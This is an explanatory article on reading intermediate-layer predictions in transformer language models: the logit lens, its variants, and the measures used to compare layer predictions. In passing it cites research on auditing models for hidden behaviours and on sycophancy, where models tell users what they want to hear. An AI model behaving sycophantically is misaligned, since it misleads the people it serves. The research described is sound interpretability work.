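# Intermediate-layer predictions in transformer language models and the latent next-token distribution

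## How a transformer arrives at a next-token prediction

A large language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, that modify an internal state one after another. Normally the model computes the probabilities only from the state after the last layer. But the earlier states have the same size and format, so anyone with access to the model's internals can compute a next-token distribution after every layer.

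Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use these intermediate-layer predictions to trace how a model reaches its output. A smaller line of work uses the change in predictions from the early layers to the last one to correct the output, on the premise that a model can hold a fact in its layers and still give the wrong answer.

### Tokens and hidden states

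The model first splits its input into tokens, which do not always match whole words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and the model keeps one such vector at every position in the text. This vector is called the hidden state, or the residual stream, because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it.

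A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same position and from earlier ones, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the state at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, associate attention mainly with moving and combining information across positions, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts. For reading out predictions the division matters less than the way both parts deliver their results, which is by addition:

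$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, counting layers from zero, and $F_l(h_l)$ is the update, the attention and MLP outputs together. Applying the rule over and over, through all $L$ layers, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)$$

so the final state is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. The updates are not independent of each other, since each layer computes its own from the sum so far.

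The model does all this at every position at once, so it computes a next-token prediction after each token of the prompt. Text generation uses only the prediction at the last position. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs again.

### From the final state to probabilities

Three operations turn the last hidden state into a distribution. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, put them in one line:

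$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The innermost, LN, is the final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding $W_U$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, some 50,000 rows in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM. Multiplying a row by the normalised state gives that token's logit, an unnormalised score that can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then makes the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

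$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Some methods first divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, to make the distribution flatter or sharper. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, regardless of the other logits.

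The later calculations use an example question from *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025): what is the capital of British Columbia? The answer is Victoria, but Vancouver is better known and a tempting mistake. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens: Vancouver, Victoria and "other", which stands for the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose also that the hidden state after some early layer decodes to the first row of logits below, and the final state to the second. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

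| | Vancouver | Victoria | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer logits | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Final logits | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Early-layer probabilities | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Final probabilities | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

For the final layer, the exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which add up to 14.44, so Vancouver's probability is 7.39 divided by 14.44, or 0.51. Vancouver leads in both distributions, so a model that always picks the most likely token gets the question wrong, but its lead is much smaller in the final layer. Vancouver's logit rises by 0.5 between the two layers, but its probability falls because Victoria's logit rises by 1.6 and the probabilities have to sum to one.

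### Why an unfinished state can be decoded

Stop the sum at some layer $l$ and the final state splits in two:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The intermediate state $h_l$ is one of the terms summed to produce the final state. It has the same dimension as the final state, so the final normalisation and the unembedding can be applied to it unchanged. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest readout, the logit lens, as keeping $h_l$, setting all later updates to zero and decoding the result. In a classical feed-forward network, by contrast, each layer replaces the previous representation, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the output of a middle layer need not be in a form that the last step can use.

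Because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the contributions of the separate terms to each logit also add up. In the toy example, a useful approximation is that the early state supplies 0.2 of Victoria's final logit and the later layers supply the other 1.6. The split isn't exact because the normalisation factor depends on the size of the state being rescaled, so an early state decoded by itself is rescaled differently than it is as part of the final sum.

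Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, but a model can still represent the same information differently at different depths. For example, it could store "Victoria" along one direction of the hidden state at layer 5 and along another at layer 30. Researchers call this representational drift, and it is the main reason more elaborate readouts exist.

Some recent models also depart from the single running sum. Hyper-connections, described in *GHC* (2026), carry several parallel residual streams per token, usually four at most, and combine them with learned weights. *GHC* reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified version. In another design, Attention Residuals, each block reads a weighted mixture of the earlier blocks' outputs instead of their plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares the variants. A model with several streams has no single obvious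 vector to decode, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The results below concern single-stream models unless stated otherwise.

### Iterative inference

The algebra makes it possible to decode an early state, but it gives no reason to expect a sensible next-token prediction rather than noise. The usual explanation for sensible early predictions is the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that the hidden state contains a running prediction and each layer refines it a little.

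Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this idea a precise form, working with image classifiers. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss (the training penalty for a bad prediction) that results from feeding a state $h$ straight into the network's final classifier. If the updates are small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_k)}{\partial h_k}$$

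Training lowers the left-hand side. One way to lower it is to make every product in the sum negative, which happens when each update points at least partly in the direction in which the loss falls. Each layer would then act something like one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network's weights, but applied to the hidden state. This argument shows what training encourages, but measurements are needed to establish whether networks behave this way, and the approximation is unreliable where the updates are large.

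In classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was negative at every layer, most clearly in the later ones. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a negative value means an angle of more than 90 degrees.) However, in two of the four networks, the first few layers changed the state by up to twice its own length, and deleting them severely reduced accuracy. They concluded that early layers mostly build representations and later layers mostly refine them.

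Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on a language model, Pythia 6.9B, over roughly 16 million tokens. In each of its 32 layers, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this is still far more than chance would produce, since random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions rarely exceed 0.0006. Even at a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers reliably lower the loss, but most of what they add does not lower it directly.

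The same team then replaced each layer in turn with one that does nothing. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other barely increased perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. This result would be expected if each layer makes a small correction to an existing guess. It could also occur if later layers made up for the missing one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) counts this second effect, known as self-repair, as further support for iterative inference.

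*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with gradual refinement. The study gave multiple-choice questions to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, decoded every layer with the logit lens and looked at how the answer letters ranked. On a set of common-sense questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 26% just before layer 25, about what guessing among four options would give, and 87% right after it. The model's final output scored 86%, so it appears to settle on an answer at that one layer. The change was less abrupt in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy jumped from 24% to 63% at layer 18 and then kept improving to 80%.

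Part of the abruptness may come from the readout. If drift prevents the unembedding from decoding the answer until layer 25, the logit lens will show a sudden decision even where the evidence built up slowly. Lombardo and colleagues found such a gap between the logit lens and a trained readout in two 32-billion-parameter models from other series, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until late in the network. The trained readout already ranked the model's eventual top token first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, and across the eight models they studied this rose to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the depth. However, they used ordinary text, and choosing a letter from a list may actually happen more suddenly than continuing a sentence.

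The idea that each layer refines a running guess is therefore best taken as a tendency, strongest in the later layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* describes this idea as compatible with the circuit hypothesis, that particular components do particular jobs along distinct pathways. For example, a layer can do the specialised job of looking up a fact about British Columbia, then add the result to the state, which raises the logit for Victoria.

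### Two meanings of "latent"

Researchers use the word "latent" for two different distributions. Belrose and colleagues use "latent prediction" for the distribution obtained by decoding the hidden state after a given layer, which is more plainly called an "intermediate-layer prediction". In the toy example, it is the early-layer row, (0.64, 0.17, 0.19). The sequence of these distributions at one token position, from the first layer to the last, is the prediction trajectory. It ends in the final-layer distribution, which the model outputs.

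In *SLED*, Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) use "latent" for an estimate of the true next-token distribution, which for the toy question would put all its weight on Victoria. They calculate this estimate, the latent target distribution $P_{\text{latent}}$, from the differences between each early layer's logits and the final ones. The calculation rests on an assumption about what those differences mean, and no one has found the distribution stored in the network. They move the model's output only part of the way towards $P_{\text{latent}}$ because they expect the estimate to contain errors of its own.

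*SLED* averages a set of targets, one estimated from each layer's difference. Rashtchian and Juan, who helped develop the method, describe it for general readers as a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers. Such an average could not put Victoria, the right answer, first in the toy example, because neither layer does. The change between the two layers does favour Victoria, by 1.6 against 0.5.

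### The three jobs of KL divergence

KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, has three uses in this area. The first is measuring agreement between distributions, such as an intermediate-layer prediction and the final-layer distribution. The second is training readouts, which Belrose and colleagues do by minimizing their divergence from the final-layer distribution. Measuring and training both use the model's own output as the standard, even when it is wrong, so a readout that copied the toy model's preference for Vancouver would get a perfect score. *SLED* instead uses KL divergence to correct that output during generation, taking its gradient on the logits to find which way to move the final logits so that the output gets closer to the latent target distribution.

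## Decoding an early layer with the model's own output layer

A lens is any fixed rule that turns an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats a saved early state as if it were the last, applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to it, and needs no training.

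### The procedure

The user runs the model on a prompt and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The user then normalises this state, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax, as the model does with its final-layer state.

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$$

Decoding every layer this way at one position gives the prediction trajectory. Researchers usually plot layers against positions in a grid, printing the top token in each cell and colouring the cell by probability or rank.

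The final state is $h_l$ plus all the later updates, so the lens gives the output the model would produce if every later update were zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the unembedding comes to depend on that vector, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding received in training.

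At the last layer, the lens should reproduce the model's output exactly, so comparing the two is a good test of the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, runs this check on every prompt. The first version of the study applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. This mistake is easy to make because some libraries normalise the last hidden state before returning it but not the earlier ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, normalises a state only if it is not already the output of a normalisation layer.

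### What goes wrong without the normalisation

Published formulas for the logit lens often omit the normalisation. Barez and colleagues omit it, and so does *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of how rewording a question changes a model's answer. Code that followed these formulas literally would give distorted probabilities.

The usual form of normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector and applies the gains. In most current models, each layer normalises the copy of the state that it reads but not the running sum itself, so the sum gets longer with depth, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the sum's length often grows by several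 orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers.

Without the final normalisation, the length of the state multiplies every logit, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. The toy model's final logits for Vancouver, Victoria and "other" are 2.0, 1.8 and 0. A state a tenth as long would give logits of 0.2, 0.18 and 0, and probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. A state ten times as long would give Vancouver 0.88 and Victoria 0.12. Early layers would spread probability more evenly than late layers just because the vectors had grown, and a researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the later layers had narrowed down the prediction.

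Changing only the scale does not reorder the tokens. *Fragile Reasoning* compares only the top tokens, to find the first layer at which they differ between two wordings, so a missing normalisation would affect its results less. It could still affect them, because the normalisation's learned gains weight the coordinates unequally and can change which token ranks first.

Including the learned bias also skews the readout, because multiplying it by the unembedding adds a fixed, token-specific amount to each logit whatever the state contains. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that in GPT-2 and BERT this bias raises the probability of frequent words. A self-described beginner's post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), suggests how much more accurate this can make an early readout look. Across 60 prompts, the token that GPT-2 small eventually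 ranked first had a median rank of 43 at the earliest layer, which fell to 910 when the bias term was subtracted. Common words are often the right continuation, so a readout that favours them scores well without using anything from the prompt. The plots in *interpreting GPT* avoided this problem by using normalised states before the learned gain and bias were applied.

### GPT-2 in 2020

The post's main example was the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, run on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, about as often as they gave nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers improved the guesses. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the readout first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and only later as the correct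 "autoregressive". The later layers did not always help. After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million" and the final output was a comma, but the actual text had "billion".

nostalgebraist measured convergence by tracking the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. That token was usually ranked near the top by the middle of the network. The KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one also fell fairly smoothly, except for one large drop right after the first layer.

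GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding a token's embedding directly returns more or less the same token. After a single layer, however, the readout was already more like the final output than the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from one to the other across the layers, and took this result as a sign that the model turns inputs into predictions almost immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine them.

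Two readers then pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, so a fall in divergence from the output doesn't establish how far a state has moved from the input. nostalgebraist added plots that measured the change from the input directly. They still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

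The early layers preserved some input tokens better than others. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, they preserved the first "plasma" strikingly well, and the model predicted the second only in its very last layers. Perhaps the model preserves rare words so that it can copy them later. But nostalgebraist noted that the pieces of "GPT", also a rare string, were not preserved in the same way. In GPT-2, then, the input token stops being the top prediction almost immediately, but a trace of it can last much longer.

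As the post observes, a network could rotate its hidden state arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, in which case the lens would return noise. But layers add to the state, so they can easily keep its coordinates unchanged. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both make it likely, though not certain, that the layers share a format.

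### Keeping the last layer

In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that tried the lens on more models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an openly released family similar in design to GPT-3, from which the plain lens extracted little of use. The notebook therefore introduced a variant that keeps the last transformer layer as part of the readout:

$$q_l^{\mathrm{ext}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l))\big)$$

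This method skips the layers between layer $l$ and the last layer and runs the last layer on the early state. If the last layer converts the state into the format the unembedding needs, the early state gets the same conversion. But the last layer's attention also brings in information from other positions, and its MLP can promote tokens, so a word in the readout may come as much from the last layer as from layer $l$.

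The variant helped only partly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, about two-thirds of the way through the network. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies a similar method to Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and then finishes with two more transformer blocks, called the coda. The paper decodes the states from the repeated layers with both the plain logit lens and a "coda lens" that keeps those two blocks.

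### Implausible readouts and returned inputs

Belrose and colleagues saw problems like GPT-Neo's in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. At many layers, the top tokens were not plausible continuations of the text.

In both BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens frequently returned the current input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. After "The capital of British Columbia is", such a readout would give "is". In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token was gone from the readout after one layer. When the lens returns the input token, the hidden state still holds that token in a form the unembedding can pick up, but the readout is not a next-token prediction. Treating it as one would lead to the conclusion that the model expected the word to repeat. In BLOOM 560M, the input token gets a very high probability at many layers and positions, so high confidence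 does not show that a readout is a next-token prediction.

This also makes models hard to compare. A plot for GPT-2 mostly shows guesses about the next word, while the same plot for BLOOM may show the word the model has just read. The plot can also change from one to the other partway up a single network.

### Systematic bias

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some tokens across the board. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text. Call the average $\bar p(v)$ for the final output and $\bar q_l(v)$ for the lens at layer $l$. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

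$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_l) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_l(v)}$$

An early layer has had less processing, so its predictions can be expected to have large errors at individual positions. If these errors cancel out over the whole sample, the bias is zero. Low bias alone is easy to achieve, because even a readout that ignored the text and always gave each token its average probability would have zero bias.

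In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the readout. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens 16 times less probability than the final layer does, on a geometric average weighted by $\bar p$, and 5 bits means 32 times less. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the 75 times larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005.

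Belrose and colleagues connect this to the principle that a rational forecaster who expects to hold a probability of 30% tomorrow, averaging over the evidence that might arrive, should already hold 30% today. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives a group of tokens 2% on average and the final layer gives them 30%. If the final layer is about right, a bettor could pay 2 cents, at layer 10's odds, for a ticket worth a dollar whenever one of those tokens comes next, and each ticket would return about 30 cents on average. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits incoherent beliefs in this way a Dutch book.

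They conclude that a logit-lens trajectory can't be interpreted as a belief changing in response to evidence. This is a fair objection to the readout, but it doesn't show that the model is irrational. If the later layers add the same constant on every input, the decoded probabilities will shift predictably even though the model's information hasn't changed. A learned correction for each layer can add the missing constant, and this correction is one half of the tuned lens.

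### Drift and outlier dimensions

A constant offset is comparatively easy to fix. Representational drift is harder, because the directions that carry the information change. To look for it, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for every layer of Pythia 12B, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. They then compared the tables for each pair of layers using

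$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. The measure ignores the general growth of hidden states with depth.

Two coordinates that became outliers at layer 4 dominated the comparison at first, because variance scales with the square. A coordinate that varies 100 times as much as the others has 10,000 times their variance. With those two removed, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with distance. The final layer's covariance also often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, which decodes every state as if it were in the final layer's format.

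The evidence for drift is indirect, because covariance measures which coordinates vary together but not what they encode. Two layers could have identical covariance and still store "Victoria" along different directions. Their covariance could also differ only because the later layer had added new information, while the direction for "Victoria" stayed the same.

Outlier dimensions can also spoil a readout directly. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes extreme cases, called massive activations, in which single coordinates at particular tokens are far larger than everything around them. Their size depends heavily on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

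Massive activations distort the readout through normalisation. If a state has 1,500 coordinates, one at 8,000 and the others around 1, its root mean square is about 207. Normalising then shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.005, and the outlier almost entirely determines the readout. The model itself largely avoids this problem because massive activations diminish in the final layers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). In a middle layer they are still at full size, so a lens applied there may show no prediction even when the layer contains the information.

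Whether an outlier dimension matters depends on the token position. In Llama-3.1, a single dimension accounts for 32% of the variance in the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) raises the concern that this dimension contaminated all of its measurements, but finds that the outlier is absent at the token position where the model makes its decision.

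### How researchers use the lens now

The logit lens is still a common first look inside a model, including in settings beyond ordinary text. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. In its examples, intermediate layers sometimes decode to a word the user is about to say. After the user said "their", one readout was "pro", and the next word was "pros". The examples were selected, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

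*AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, gives the lens to an AI agent acting as auditor. The tool decodes layer 50 on 50 prompts and keeps only positions where the KL divergence from the final layer is above 12. These large divergences are useful to the auditor because they might reveal something that the model represents but doesn't output. The filter is imprecise, since drift, bias and outliers can also produce large divergences.

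Barez and colleagues call this decoding method correlational because it finds information that can be recovered from a state without testing whether the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a highly ranked token, and that information the model uses may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) illustrates the gap between what the lens can decode and what affects the model's answer. Liang and Pan trained a small model to do two-step arithmetic through six internal "thought" positions instead of written reasoning. The lens recovered the intermediate result at all six, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. They then corrupted an input needed for that result and replaced hidden states with ones from a correct run. This restored much of the accuracy when done at the early thought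 positions but none at the later ones, even though the lens decoded the number just as well there.

Many studies therefore pair the lens with a second method. Rana found that the probability of a forbidden word stays near zero through the first 22 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers and rises only in the last six. The near-zero probability could mean that the word is absent from the early layers or that the lens can't decode it there. Swapping in hidden states from a run without the instruction forbidding the word had no effect in the first 18 layers and a large effect in the last few. This supports the late timing, at least for the instruction's influence at the answer position. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reran its analysis with a tuned lens on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens significantly affected the results, but the rerun used one random seed and only some of the layers.

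### Choosing a model, layers and a position

The logit lens suits pre-LN models, in which each layer normalises its input and then adds its output to an untouched running sum. The original transformer was post-LN, meaning that it normalises the sum itself after every addition:

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(h_l + F_l(h_l))$$

In a post-LN model, decoding layer $l$ directly with the output layer skips the later layers' rescalings as well as their updates. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their evaluation for this reason. Post-LN is now rare in large language models, though *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for its return.

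*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts early-layer decoding to Leela Chess Zero, a post-LN chess network with 15 layers. It sets the later layers' outputs to zero but keeps their normalisations, without their biases. Chess allows an unusually direct test of the result, because each layer's decoded move preferences can be used to play games. In a tournament where each layer always played its top move, the Elo rating rose at every layer, from 351 at the input to 2268 for the full network.

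Many users apply the lens only to later layers. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied how models convert words from one script to another. They analysed only the last ten layers, where the readouts were coherent, and counted a token only if it ranked first with a probability above 0.1. Limits like these remove a lot of noise, but the results can't show when information first appears, because it could have been present earlier in a form that the lens can't decode.

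Intermediate results may sit at positions other than the last one in the prompt, which is the natural one to decode when studying the model's next word. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations between entities. In one model, the lens recovered every intermediate entity at the equals sign that ends the input, but did poorly at the positions of the relations. In another, the intermediate entities appeared at the relation positions, moving along the sequence as the computation progressed. Decoding only one position would have missed the process in one of these models.

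The lens decodes single tokens, but tokenisation may split a word into several. Rana tracked only the first token of such words, and confirmed the main findings on the 1,071 prompts where the word was normally one token. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrated their findings with the older Llama-2-13B because it has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Llama-3 splits those characters into bytes, so its readouts are fragments that are hard to recognise.

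## Measuring how far an early prediction is from the final one

After using a lens to get a distribution for every layer, researchers usually summarize the gap between each one and the final-layer distribution as a single number and plot it against depth. They use several such measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same two layers. The table applies them to the toy question about the capital of British Columbia. The early layer gives Vancouver, Victoria and "other" probabilities of 0.64, 0.17 and 0.19, and the final layer gives them 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07.

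| Measure | Toy value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from final to early | 0.19 nats |
| KL divergence from early to final | 0.18 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.045 nats |
| Top-1 agreement | Yes (Vancouver) |
| Rank of Victoria | Third early, second final |
| Entropy | 0.91 nats early, 0.89 final |
| Cosine of the raw logits | 0.81 |
| Cosine of the centred logits | 0.52 |

### KL divergence in each direction

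Write $p$ for the final-layer distribution and $q_l$ for the one decoded at layer $l$. The KL divergence from final to early is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_{l,i}}$$

In the toy example, Vancouver contributes −0.11, Victoria 0.37 and "other" −0.07, for a total of 0.19. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, as here, and in bits when computed with the base-2 logarithm; 0.19 nats is about 0.27 bits. It measures how much more surprised, on average, someone relying on the early prediction would be than someone relying on the final one, if the next token really came from the final-layer distribution.

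Swapping the distributions weights each token by its early probability instead. This hardly changes the total in the toy example because the example is mild. Suppose the early layer gave Vancouver 99.9% and Victoria 0.1%, and the final layer gave them 50% each. The divergence from final to early would be 2.76 nats, and the reverse only 0.69. The final-to-early divergence is large when a token with high final probability has almost no early probability, while the early-to-final divergence is large when a token with high early probability has almost no final probability. Final to early is the usual choice, both for comparing layers and for training readouts.

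KL divergence has no upper limit. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist capped the colour scale at 30 because much larger values would have hidden every other difference. The divergence can become infinite if rounding turns a small probability into zero, so some programs first add a tiny constant, which then affects the result. With a constant of $10^{-10}$, the divergence is about 23 nats when one distribution is certain of a token and the other gives it no probability. A smaller constant would make it larger.

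### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = (p + q_l)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q_l) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_l\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. The toy value of 0.045 nats is about 6% of the maximum. The drawback of this measure is that it changes little when the distributions are far apart. If the final layer assigns a token probability 1, lowering the token's early probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence only from 0.67 to 0.69 nats, but doubles the KL divergence from final to early, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. A plot of Jensen-Shannon divergence can therefore look flat across early layers even when their predictions are getting closer to the final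 one.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL divergence and the cosine of the hidden states on one task. The paper calls a token "deep-thinking" if its prediction first comes within 0.5 of the final one in roughly the last 15% of the layers, and correlates the share of such tokens in an answer with accuracy. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B on two mathematics competitions, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.90 with Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.63 and 0.17 with the cosine, and −0.70 and 0.41 with KL divergence.

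Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence did badly because it is asymmetric and becomes artificially small when early predictions are flat. But the divergence is large, 10.8 nats, when the early prediction is uniform over 50,000 tokens and the final one gives a single token a probability of 100%. A simpler explanation is that they used a threshold of 0.5 for all three measures. When the final layer gives a token a probability of 100%, the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls below 0.5 nats once the early layer gives that token about 12%, but the KL divergence stays above 0.5 until the early layer gives it 61%. Because of this shared threshold, and because each correlation is based on just five groups of answers, the experiment is weak evidence that one measure is better than another. It is good evidence that a threshold chosen for one measure shouldn't be reused for the others.

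### Top-1 agreement, rank and entropy

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which two layers have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but misses any change in probability that leaves the top token the same. The toy layers agree on Vancouver, although Victoria's probability more than doubles and Vancouver's lead shrinks from 0.44 to 0.09. Conversely, when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can turn agreement into disagreement.

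A model can appear to settle on its prediction by the middle of the network if we compare only top tokens, but not until the end if we compare full distributions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which decodes the layers of models trained on protein sequences, found that agreement with the final prediction was often fairly high in early layers, while KL divergence fell clearly only towards the later ones. The paper interprets this to mean that the top choice is often fixed early and later layers mainly adjust the confidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the median KL divergence across 500 yes-or-no questions stayed above 0.1 nats until the last one to three layers of every model.

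The rank of a chosen token, such as the model's eventual choice or the correct answer, changes more gradually than top-1 agreement. However, rank is a poor guide to probability. The second-ranked token might have a probability of 49% or 0.1%, and a token that rises from rank 10,000 to rank 100 may gain almost no probability. A few positions with ranks in the thousands can also dominate a mean, so a median is usually safer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) instead record the earliest layer at which the eventual token reaches a given rank. Because a token can reach the top ranks, drop out and return, they also checked the last layer at which it crosses into that rank, with similar results.

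Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, which for three tokens gives 1.10 nats. The two toy layers have almost the same entropy, 0.91 and 0.89, despite the large shift towards Victoria. Swapping the probabilities of Vancouver and Victoria would not change the entropy. Entropy is still useful alongside KL divergence, because a layer's prediction can be far from the final output either by spreading probability over many tokens or by concentrating it on a different token, and entropy helps to distinguish these cases.

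### Which vectors the cosine compares

"Cosine similarity between layers" can mean several things. The simplest version compares two hidden states directly, without a lens. It measures how much the hidden state has changed direction, not how much the prediction has changed. A state can turn in a direction that barely affects the logits, and a small turn in another direction can change the top token.

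Content that two states share can also hide the difference between them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares the average hidden states for three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. At layer 18, the cosine distances (one minus the similarity) between the raw averages were at most 0.01, because all three shared so much information about the situation. After the shared part was subtracted, the distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. The three kinds were perfectly separable in the hidden states at that layer, yet the KL divergences between their logit-lens predictions and a baseline were at most 0.04. By layer 33, those divergences were between 12 and 19. Hidden states can therefore differ even when the divergence between their decoded predictions is small.

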